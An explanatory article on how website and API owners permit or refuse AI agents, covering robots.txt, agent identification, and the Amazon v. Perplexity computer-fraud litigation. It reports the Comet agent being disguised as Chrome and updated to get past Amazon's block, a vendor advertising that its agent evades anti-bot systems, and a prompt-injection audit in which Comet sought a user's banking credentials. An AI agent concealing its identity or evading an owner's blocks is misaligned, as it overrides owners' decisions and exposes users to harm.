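# Third-party consent to AI agents: how website operators, maintainers and API owners can permit or refuse them

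## What it means for a system owner to consent to an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as clicking, buying or submitting code, to carry out a task. Many of these actions take place on systems that belong to someone other than the person who set the task or the company that built the agent, such as a shop's website, an airline's booking system or a public code repository. Whoever controls such a system may welcome the agent, tolerate it, restrict it or want it gone. Third-party consent is that person's decision to allow or refuse the agent. The subject includes how an owner can express this decision, whom it binds, and how an agent's developer can learn of it.

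Website operators have dealt with automated visitors for decades, mostly search engines copying pages. Agents change the problem because they log in, fill in forms and pay, as customers do. AI bots of all kinds accounted for 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025, according to Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of browsing agents, quotes this figure.

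Every case has three parties. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, usually its user. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, such as Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and the AI assistant inside it. The system owner is whoever, other than the principal, controls the website, code repository or other system on which the agent acts. The user has signed up for the provider's product, but the owner may have no relationship with the provider. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, that such an owner may also have no way to negotiate terms with the provider or to check that it keeps them.

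### One purchase, two permissions

A hypothetical theatre has four systems that an agent might use. The first two are a public programme page and customer accounts for buying tickets. The third is a booking API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' programs look up seats and place orders without using the web pages. The fourth is an open-source library that draws the auditorium's seat map, published in a repository where anyone may propose changes.

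The theatre lets agents read the programme and buy up to four tickets for a customer. It refuses bulk buying for resale, and worries about this most on the API, where a program could buy every seat in seconds. It accepts code from an agent only if a human takes responsibility for it.

A customer, Ana, now tells an agent to buy two seats for Saturday and spend no more than £80. Her instruction determines what the agent may do with her money and her card, but she doesn't own the theatre's servers, so the theatre's rule determines what the agent may do on them.

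An agent can have one of these permissions without the other. If Ana asks for twelve seats to resell, she has permitted the purchase but the theatre has refused it. If the agent misreads the page and buys four seats at £60 each, the purchase is within the theatre's limit, but Ana never agreed to spend £240. Under European law, an agent's click binds the user only within the authority she gave it, as Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*. The exception is apparent authority, which roughly means that the seller had good reason to believe the agent had that authority.

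Users and system owners normally can't see the limits the other has set for an agent. A user can restrict an agent through its instructions, and a provider can block certain actions, but South, Marro and colleagues (2025) observe in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the service the agent visits is never told about these restrictions. In their example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as the physician and opens every record, including a video that the text-only agent cannot process, and the agent returns a diagnosis based on the text alone. The paper proposes a credential that would let a service verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person granted it the necessary permissions. Rida describes a similar mechanism in the EU's digital identity wallet,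 an electronic statement that one party may spend up to €100 on behalf of another.

Either device could have stopped the £240 order, but neither would supply the theatre's permission. They prove what the user allowed, and a seller may not want the sale even when that proof is valid.

### What the owner can see of each kind of visitor

Every web request comes from an IP address and includes a user agent string, which names the visiting program. Anyone can falsify the string, but the address is harder to fake, so Google tells site owners to check both, along with the host name registered for the address, to confirm that a visitor is one of its crawlers. These signals are more useful for some kinds of visitors than for others.

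A crawler is a program that fetches many pages on its operator's own schedule, for search or model training. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search features, and publishes the names and IP addresses of both. Crawlers like these are the easy case for consent because they appear in the theatre's logs as named programs from checkable addresses, and they read public pages without logging in.

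A user-triggered fetcher is a program that fetches a page because a user has asked for something. If Ana asks ChatGPT what is on this Saturday, a fetcher named ChatGPT-User may open the theatre's programme page. The theatre again gets a name and a checkable address, but cannot tell who asked or why. The companies that run these fetchers also hold them to looser rules. A site can use a robots.txt file to ask named automated programs to stay away from some or all of its pages. OpenAI warns in its documentation that these rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, and Google states that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them. Both companies say this is because a person started the request.

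An agent in the user's own browser is much harder to spot. When Ana uses Comet, the theatre sees her home connection, an ordinary-looking browser and her login cookie, the string a site uses to recognise a returning customer. The browser on her computer requests the theatre's page and displays it. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. According to the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, only the browser contacts the website. The browser also holds the cookie. A US appeals court accepted that description in August 2026 and held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

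Wang and colleagues tested whether a website can tell agents from people. They built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and sent seven agents and 56 students through it. On the same Mac, three of the agents had identical browser fingerprints, the technical traits, such as screen size and fonts, that a page can read from a browser. But their behaviour differed from people's. Comet pasted text into fields where people type, and human keystrokes were slower and far less regular than those of any agent. A classifier trained on such differences told all seven agents and the humans apart almost perfectly, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one of the seven. The students came from a single university, and a developer could make an agent's typing more human. Still, an owner with the means to record and analyse behaviour could find these differences, which a small theatre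 reading its server log would miss.

An agent that runs on the provider's servers uses a browser in a data centre. Google's agent identifies itself as Google-Agent, and Google publishes a separate list of the addresses it uses. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent goes further by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests, which the receiving site can check. Even when an agent doesn't identify itself, the rented machine it runs on tends to look unusual. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. If Ana logs in through such an agent, the theatre sees her account being used from a machine that is clearly not hers.

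Providers don't have to identify their agents, and many don't. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents they studied published stable user agent strings and IP address ranges. Six used Chrome-like user agent strings and residential or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

The last kind is an agent with its own account, which logs in under its own name instead of its user's. The theatre then has a customer record or an API key with a history, which it can limit or suspend without affecting Ana. But an email address and a password do not show that the holder is software or who it is buying for. To find out, the theatre would have to ask at sign-up and rely on the answer being true.

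These categories describe visits, and one company's products can make several kinds. OpenAI has the crawler GPTBot, the fetcher ChatGPT-User, the Atlas browser, which runs on the user's machine, and ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Whether the theatre allows ChatGPT therefore depends on which of these is visiting.

### Express consent, implied consent and the missing block

Most legal writing on permission to use computers concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against accessing computers without authorization. Grimmelmann (2016) argues in *Consenting to Computer Use* that courts and scholars wrongly looked for the meaning of "authorization" in what the user does. A prankster who wipes a company's hard drive commits vandalism, but an IT contractor may do the same thing as part of the job. The only difference is what the owner allows. Because the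 owner is nearly always absent when the software is used, strangers have to interpret whatever indication of permission she left when she set it up.

The clearest indication is express consent, where the owner states the permission. An owner can also refuse expressly. To give consent, the theatre could sign a contract with a ticket agency or issue an API key with written limits. It could also approve the installation of a named app on its account or repository, with a stated list of permitted actions.

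A site owner gives implied consent by putting a page online. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, compares a home with a shop. An unlocked door doesn't entitle a stranger to enter a home, but during working hours it invites people into a shop. That invitation covers the front door, but not the chimney or a room marked "Employees Only". Kerr treats most of the web like the shop, and wrote on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the web's open norms authorize most kinds of use. Behind a login, his proposed rule limits access to "the authenticated user or his agent", a phrase he published years before people could give their passwords to AI browsers such as Comet.

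So the theatre's programme page carries an implied invitation to read, which seems to extend to a reader's software. Consent to anything beyond reading is harder to infer. Kerr concedes that shared norms for computers may not exist yet, and he cites Matthew Kugler's survey of 593 American adults, in which respondents were reluctant to consider computer use authorized. They rated an employee's authorization to check the weather on a work computer for personal reasons at an average of 2.32 on a scale from one to six.

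Grimmelmann retells an 1871 Alabama larceny case that fits the theatre's worry about resale. A storekeeper left a box of matches on the counter for customers to light their pipes, and a man named Mitchum took the whole box. The storekeeper had consented, without saying so, to every customer taking a match, but that consent did not cover taking the box.

The absence of a block is even weaker evidence of consent. In *Regina v. Hands*, an English case of 1887, the defendants put a worthless piece of metal into a cigarette machine in place of a penny. The machine delivered a cigarette, but the court found larceny because the owner had agreed to part with cigarettes only for pennies. A system can thus allow something its owner has not agreed to. Suppose the theatre's order form accepts forty seats because a programmer forgot to set a maximum. The buyer is in a better position than the defendants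 in *Hands*, because the buyer paid the full price and may never have seen a limit. Grimmelmann also recognises that owners have second thoughts, and that some will claim afterwards a restriction they never made clear. When an action is unblocked and no rule is stated, it remains uncertain whether the owner consented.

Developers can treat the absence of a block as a sign that the owner does not object to their agent only if the owner could tell the agent was there. Owners mostly cannot tell when an agent is running in the user's own browser.

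Code and words can also contradict each other, as when the theatre's terms allow four tickets but its form accepts forty. Grimmelmann distinguishes factual consent, which is what the owner actually expressed, from legal consent, which is what a court will treat her as having agreed to. He calls factual consent "a function of both code and words", as quoted in Jotwell, a site of legal reviews. A court can find legal consent where the owner gave no factual consent, or find none where she did.

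### Five questions for any instrument

System owners can permit or refuse agents using files, contracts, credentials, filters and other means. Asking the same five questions about each shows what it is good for.

1. Who speaks for the system? Grimmelmann notes that a cloud company may own the computer while the website's operator decides who may use it. The theatre might rent its servers, buy its ticketing software from a vendor and filter visitors through Cloudflare, and any of these firms could turn away an agent that the theatre wants.

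2. Whom does the answer reach? OpenAI treats its robots.txt settings as independent of one another, so a line that refuses GPTBot leaves OAI-SearchBot free to read the programme. A clause in the theatre's customer terms reaches Ana, but Perplexity never signed it.

3. How finely does it separate actions? The theatre has to tell reading from buying, and four tickets from forty. Kerr cites a case in which an employee had a key to the employer's home in order to feed the pets, used it for another reason, and so committed trespass. The key itself opened the door either way, as a password does. Some credentials instead have a scope, a list of the actions that they allow their holder to take.

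4. How does the owner withdraw it? A shopkeeper can tell a visitor to leave, and the permission ends there. OpenAI says that its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a changed robots.txt file. Suspending an account works at once, but if the agent was using Ana's login, the theatre locks out Ana as well.

5. What happens if someone ignores it? When the theatre cancels an API key, the next order fails whatever the agent's developer thinks of the decision. A line in a text file stops nobody by itself. It depends on the developer's goodwill or on a law that backs it, and goodwill varies: Staufer and colleagues found the makers of one agent, Browser Use, advertising that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

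## Whose permission counts in law: the user's or the system owner's

When Ana sends Comet to buy her tickets, she has agreed to the visit, but the theatre may object. The main US statute for such a conflict is the CFAA. Congress passed it in 1984 to stop hacking, and at first it covered only government computers and those that held financial or national security data. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, such as an online shop's server.

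Violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a crime, and the victim can also sue. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to keep its AI browser, Comet, out of Amazon's store. The case led to the first federal appeals court ruling on AI agents and the CFAA, according to a law firm's note, Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

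### Access and authorization

In the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith lists what a plaintiff like Amazon must show. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorization or beyond the authorization it had, and obtained information by doing so. The computer must be a protected one, and the resulting losses must come to at least $5,000 within a year.

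Agents make the first two elements hard to apply. "Access" concerns who entered the computer, and "without authorization" concerns whether that person had permission to enter. If Ana counts as the one entering the theatre's site when she uses Comet, she needs permission, and as a customer with a login she seems to have it. If Perplexity counts as the one entering, a court has to decide whether Ana can give it permission or only the theatre can. A court that finds the defendant never accessed the computer can reject the claim without deciding whose permission counts.

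Judges also read the CFAA cautiously because it is mainly a criminal statute. The meaning they give a word in a civil suit also applies in prosecutions. Under the rule of lenity, they resolve a true ambiguity in the defendant's favour.

### Three decisions from before AI agents

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and put up technical blocks, but Power carried on. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power liable for continuing after the letter.

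The judges thought that, until the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have taken the users' agreement as permission to access Facebook's computers. They compared it to letting a friend use one's computer. Facebook's refusal then overrode that permission. The court added that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once an owner has revoked permission, a passage that Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) later quoted to Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist*.

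In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what it means to exceed one's authorization. A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The court held that people exceed their authorization when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or databases, but not when they use a permitted part for a bad reason. Ana's login opens the theatre's order form, so if she buys twelve seats to resell, she breaks the theatre's rule about buying but doesn't seem to enter anything that is closed to her.

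In the third case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had used software to collect data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read. The Ninth Circuit concluded that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", but LinkedIn eventually won on a contract claim. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that the lower court found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

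By 2025, an owner in the western states could do little under the CFAA about software that read its public pages, but it had a much stronger position on pages behind a login. There, it could write to an outside company and tell it to stay out, as Amazon did, and expect the letter to override whatever the company's users had agreed to.

### The dispute over Comet

Amazon's objections go back to November 2024, before Comet existed. Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers could have trouble returning goods bought on an account that wasn't theirs. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to end this practice and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

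Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, runs on the customer's computer and uses the customer's own account. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter the store, and it repeated the refusal afterwards. In Smith's account, the dispute was mainly about the user agent string. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal when the assistant was active, and Amazon needed that signal to block it. Kaba accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome.

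In August 2025 Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko. He answered that Comet was not "agentic", which contradicted the company's marketing, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon says Perplexity designed the update to do this. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the user agent string after the block.

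Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. On 31 October it gave Perplexity until the following Monday to promise to identify its agent and stop evading Amazon's barriers. Perplexity accused Amazon in a blog post of using legal threats to "block innovation and make life worse for people" (Insurance Journal, 2025), and Amazon sued.

As in *Power Ventures*, users had agreed, Amazon had refused in writing, and Perplexity had found a way round a block. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet's agent out while the case went on. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to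 detect and block Comet, which took Amazon's losses well past $5,000.

Chesney had indicated in a tentative ruling that the case was close, and her written order was short. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, Kieran McCarthy recalls calling her decision "a shockingly poor effort". The Ninth Circuit paused the order a week later, so it never took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

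### What the Ninth Circuit decided

At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law much older than AI agents, according to *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026). On 4 August the three judges set the injunction aside.

Perplexity had compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout, though nobody would say that Apple had visited the store. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas Comet's assistant moves through the store by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also argued that if the assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", as Perplexity had said, its actions are those of the company whose servers direct it.

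Smith begins with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" covers people and companies, but the assistant is a tool, "not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon. The remaining question is whether Perplexity used the tool to gain access. *Van Buren* had described access as entering a system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers send instructions to the assistant but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges held that sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry, so the customer is the one who enters, using the assistant.

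*Power Ventures* was not an obstacle, because the court had assumed in 2016 that Power accessed Facebook and had discussed only authorization. Perplexity's preferred precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that recorded data Facebook had already sent to its users. That case didn't quite fit either, because the extension collected data passively and Comet's assistant does more than that.

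The rule of lenity supported the same conclusion. If Perplexity's access were a crime, a customer who asked it to shop might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding that crime. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon had also sued under a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and this part of the opinion is less convincing. The California law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers direct the assistant's clicks, which reach Amazon, so Perplexity arguably causes the access. The judges accepted that the California definition might be broader, but answered that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person is the user. They did not explain why the user and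 Perplexity could not both qualify.

The Ninth Circuit stopped at the question of access and did not reach authorization. It therefore neither endorsed nor rejected Chesney's finding that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. *Power Ventures* also remains law, as McCarthy notes. An owner's refusal can still override a user's consent when the company that receives the refusal is also the one that accesses the system.

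The court limited its ruling in other ways. It was reviewing a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. The holding applies to the assistant as the filings described it, and the court left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers itself. The court did not consider claims outside computer-crime law, and it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

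On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). It called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then returned to the district court, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. The accusation has not yet been proven, but the August ruling depends on what those servers do, and the judges said a different record might lead to a different answer.

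### The case for the owner's refusal

An agent acting in a customer's account can do harm that the system owner has to deal with. Text hidden in a web page or email can trick an AI model into following a stranger's instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Kaba cites a security audit in which Comet scanned an obvious phishing email, opened the malicious site and asked its user for banking credentials. If a tricked agent orders the wrong goods, the customer will probably complain to the shop. The shop cannot measure or limit this risk while the agent looks like any other copy of Chrome.

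Amazon had little evidence that this was happening in its own store. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had dealt with them anyway. The appeals court called the evidence limited.

Kaba objects that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while it disclaims responsibility for keeping them safe. A promise to leave passwords on the customer's computer would only partly address this objection, because the assistant also sends screenshots to Perplexity, and a screenshot of an account page can show what the customer bought and where she lives.

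The broadest argument is that businesses choose whom they trade with. Constantin reports that after Amazon also blocked Meta's shopping assistant, Muse, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that such applications should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Hendrickson compared them to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to be listed. The comparison fits the theatre, which may not want an outside company selling its seats, but it fits Ana less well because she already has an account there and is buying for herself.

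Owners also design the purchase process. Kaba complains that Comet doesn't offer to add an item to a customer's existing delivery and may not pick the best price. An agent booking seats at the theatre might skip the notice that a pillar blocks the view from row K. The appeals court gave this kind of harm little weight. It thought the damage to the shopping experience was rather abstract, as was the question of how far customers who had chosen to use the assistant would hold it responsible.

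Amazon demanded that Perplexity identify its agent and accept Amazon's decision about that agent. The arguments about security and credentials support the demand for identification well. They support a right to refuse every agent for any reason less well, so for that Amazon has to rely on its freedom to choose its partners. But an owner that doesn't want an agent will probably block it once it identifies itself, so a provider will find it hard to agree to one demand without the other.

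### The case for the user's choice

Perplexity's defenders argue from what the customer is allowed to do. Ana may buy tickets from the theatre, and she may use a screen reader, a password manager or a friend to help her. They see an AI assistant as one more kind of help. The digital-rights group EFF called the ruling legally and technically correct because the users operate the tool.

A proposal published by the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* goes further than the court did. It would presume that an agent inherits its user's authorization. Because the presumption applies to authorization itself, it would matter even where the provider accesses the system. Ana's agent could open her orders because she can, but not another customer's. Kerr's proposed rule for logins would have much the same effect.

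Owners set their customers' permissions with human customers in mind, which leaves gaps when an agent inherits them. The theatre limits an order to four tickets, and Ana's agent would inherit that limit. But the theatre never limited how often a customer may reload the seat map, because no person reloads it a thousand times an hour. An agent might, and it would have no rule to inherit. The Alabama storekeeper hadn't stated a limit on taking his matches either, but that did not protect the man who took them all.

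A presumption also needs a rule for what overrides it. If the owner's express refusal is enough, the result is the same as in *Power Ventures*, where the user's consent counted until the owner objected. If a refusal is never enough, the theatre has to admit every agent that any customer chooses, including badly made ones. Courts could uphold only refusals made for a good reason, such as a security problem, but they would then have to judge owners' reasons, and the CFAA provides no standard for doing so.

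The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned in a brief, summarised in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon's reading of the law would chill journalism and research in the public interest. If an owner's refusal can make automated reading a crime, a company can forbid the tools reporters would use to examine it. *hiQ* gives researchers some protection on public pages, but much of what they might study, such as the posts or prices a site shows a particular person, appears only after a login.

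The danger of prosecution persuaded the Ninth Circuit, but its ruling may expose users to action by an aggrieved site owner if they are the ones who access the site. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Comet's users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon suspended some customers' accounts before changing its mind, and suggests that action against users may be the more appropriate legal remedy. A CFAA claim against a customer looks weak under *Van Buren*, since she has a valid login and enters only the areas it opens. A claim that she broke the site's terms does not face that obstacle.

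The competition objection is about Amazon's motive. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and to "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon launched its own agentic products in 2025. It also has reason to prefer human visitors if it earns money by showing them advertisements, which an agent told to find the cheapest kettle may ignore. Amazon's security concerns may still be sincere, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason was decisive.

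The CFAA isn't suited to this objection, because liability depends on whether the owner gave permission, whatever the reason for refusing. Any rule on whether Amazon may shut out a rival would also determine whether the theatre may shut out ticket touts. Competition law can take account of a company's size and its effect on rivals. Legislators can also require a whole industry to admit outside services, as open-banking rules do for banks. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on competition, though it said that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

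### An agent on the provider's own servers

When Ana buys her tickets through ChatGPT Agent instead of Comet, OpenAI's machines send the requests to the theatre and keep her logged in. The August ruling was decided on the fact that the provider's servers never contacted the site, which isn't true here. Ropes & Gray expects that such a design "may yield a different result". If OpenAI, rather than Ana, is accessing the theatre's computers, *Power Ventures* applies, and a clear letter from the theatre could override Ana's permission.

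A court might still say that Ana does the accessing. Goldman cites *Cablevision*, in which a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Ana's request for two seats on Saturday is, in a sense, like pressing that button. But *Cablevision* was about copyright, and its customers chose the programme to record, whereas Ana's agent works out most of the steps itself.

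Another of Goldman's examples, a 2007 case over Hannah Montana concert tickets, is closer to the theatre's business. Ticketmaster sued a software company called RMG and won on several legal theories. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, ticket brokers used RMG's software to grab scarce seats, and RMG relayed their requests through its own IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He thinks courts will now look closely at what a provider does to help its users, and that at some "currently invisible line" the provider will count as the one acting. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

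Moving the browser to a data centre strengthens the owner's argument about credentials, because the provider's machines now hold the logged-in sessions of many customers and a single break-in could expose all of them. But it weakens the argument about identification. The theatre can recognise an agent far more easily when it visits from a data centre's address than from Ana's home, and ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests. If the owner can identify an agent, it can block it, so it has less need to go to court.

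Little changes for the user when the agent runs on the provider's server. Ana gives the same instruction and gets the same seats, and it would be strange if her right to use a helper depended on where its browser runs. She also still risks prosecution, because if the provider is an intruder, the customer who sent it may be an accomplice. The Ninth Circuit wanted to avoid that outcome, so the rule of lenity might help the provider of a server-based agent even though its machines contact the site.

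Under another line of cases, providers could be liable even when they leave the browsing to someone else. Ryanair sued Booking Holdings over scraping from the part of the airline's site that requires a login. Booking argued that the CFAA applies only to whoever carries out the access, but the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground. According to IAPP, the court held that a company may be liable if it directs, induces or controls another's violation. A provider that rents its browsers from a contractor could face such a claim. The claim would be harder to make in Comet's case, because it requires that someone has violated the CFAA, and a customer shopping in her own account probably has not.

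For now, American law gives developers a reason to run agents on users' own machines. Ropes & Gray advise that an agent is less likely to raise concerns under the CFAA if the user's device contacts the site. Site owners also find these agents the hardest to recognise. The law thus favours the design that gives owners the least information, which seems a poor result even if the case was decided correctly.

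### What the theatre can rely on

The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts only in the western United States, and other American courts may disagree. A theatre that charges in pounds may also need to consider British law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats access as unauthorised when a person is not entitled to control that kind of access and lacks the consent of someone who is. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems refers to authorisation by the owner or another right holder, and countries' duty to punish illegal access under it applies only where the intruder gets past a security measure. Neither the Act nor the directive mentions software that acts for a customer.

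Under the American cases, the theatre cannot use the CFAA to stop agents from reading its public programme page, no matter what it writes to the agents' makers. The same is probably true of the public part of its seat-map repository. It also cannot count on the CFAA against Perplexity when Ana uses Comet in her own account. It can instead suspend the account or rely on the terms she accepted.

The theatre would have a better claim against a provider whose own servers log in to customer accounts, though no appeals court has yet decided such a case. *Power Ventures* suggests that the theatre should write to the provider, name the agent and state what it refuses, because until then the provider may be able to rely on its users' consent. A technical block would reinforce the letter. The theatre should also record the hours its staff spend on the problem, since a small organisation may struggle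 to show $5,000 in losses.

A program that uses the theatre's booking API with a stolen key, or one that the theatre has cancelled, enters a part of the system that is closed to it, which is the kind of conduct the CFAA most clearly covers. But under *Van Buren*, a ticket agency that holds a valid key and buys forty seats has probably misused access it was entitled to, so the theatre would have to sue over the contract.

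The August ruling does not give developers permission either. It decided who accesses Amazon when someone uses Comet, and left Amazon free to refuse agents in its terms and to block them if it can detect them. An owner who goes to court will probably have to wait. Amazon asked for its injunction in November 2025 and won it in March 2026, but Comet's agent never had to stop using Amazon's store.

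## Permitting and refusing agents in files that machines read

Instead of going to court, an owner can publish a file. The oldest kind is robots.txt, which Martijn Koster devised in 1994 to reduce the load that crawlers put on servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as a formal standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022. Newer proposals would let owners set rules that robots.txt can't express, such as which buttons an agent may click or whether a company may train a model on a page.

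### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Under the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), a crawler first requests a file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. Each host needs its own file. If the theatre runs its booking API on a separate host, the file on its main website doesn't cover the API. It also doesn't cover the seat-map library, because the company that hosts the repository controls robots.txt there.

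If the server reports that the file isn't available, typically with a "404 Not Found", the crawler may fetch anything. If the server fails, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. If the failure lasts a long time, for example 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing.

The crawler then looks for its group, which is one or more user-agent lines followed by rules. It compares these lines with its own short name, such as GPTBot, ignoring case. If several groups have that name, it combines them. If none do, it uses the group marked with an asterisk, and if there isn't one, no rules apply to it.

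Finally, the crawler compares the requested address with the paths in the group's Allow and Disallow lines. The line with the longest matching path applies, regardless of its position in the group. If an Allow and a Disallow line match equally well, the Allow line should apply. A page that matches no line is allowed.

Suppose the theatre publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
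Disallow: /book/
Allow: /book/access-guide

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /book/
```

A search crawler without its own group may read the programme but should stay out of customer accounts and the booking pages, except for the page about wheelchair access. That page's address matches both `/book/` and `/book/access-guide`, and the rule with the longer path applies.

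| Visitor | Group that applies | What the theatre has asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | its own | Stay off the whole site |
| OAI-SearchBot | `*` | Stay out of accounts and booking, except the access guide |
| ChatGPT-User | its own | Stay out of booking |
| Comet in Ana's browser | none in practice | Nothing that it would look for |

The theatre should have repeated the `/account/` line in the group for ChatGPT-User. A program with its own group ignores the asterisk group, so that line no longer applies to ChatGPT-User. The login page still protects the accounts, but on a site that relied on robots.txt alone, adding a group to restrict the program would have opened the account pages to it.

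Koster and colleagues state that the rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization". They also warn that listing a path makes it public, since anyone can read the file. A theatre that wants to hide an unannounced season should put the page behind a password rather than list its address under Disallow.

### Why the file fits agents badly

A robots.txt file can ask agents not to fetch an address, but it can't limit what they do there. A theatre can't use it to limit how many tickets an agent buys, because an order for two tickets and an order for forty go through the same form at the same address. If the theatre disallows `/book/`, it asks well-behaved agents not to make purchases that it is happy to accept, and if it leaves the line out, it sets no limit.

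A site also needs a name to write on the user-agent line, and many agents, including Comet's assistant, don't give one. OpenAI documents its crawlers in detail but doesn't list a name for ChatGPT Agent among them. An asterisk on that line covers crawlers the owner has never heard of, but it covers an agent only if the agent's maker considers it a crawler.

Some of the names used in robots.txt don't belong to any program that visits the site. A site can name Google-Extended there to keep its pages out of Gemini's training and out of the sources Gemini consults for its answers, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google's ordinary crawler still fetches the pages for Search. Owners who want their pages found in Search but not used for training therefore need robots.txt even if they also block unwanted programs at the server.

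The providers disagree most about user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI and Google don't promise that theirs will follow robots.txt, because a person started the request. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity gives the same reason for generally ignoring the file with Perplexity-User. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it. Amazon says in its documentation that Amzn-User, which fetches pages to answer Alexa users' questions, "may not follow all robots.txt directives".

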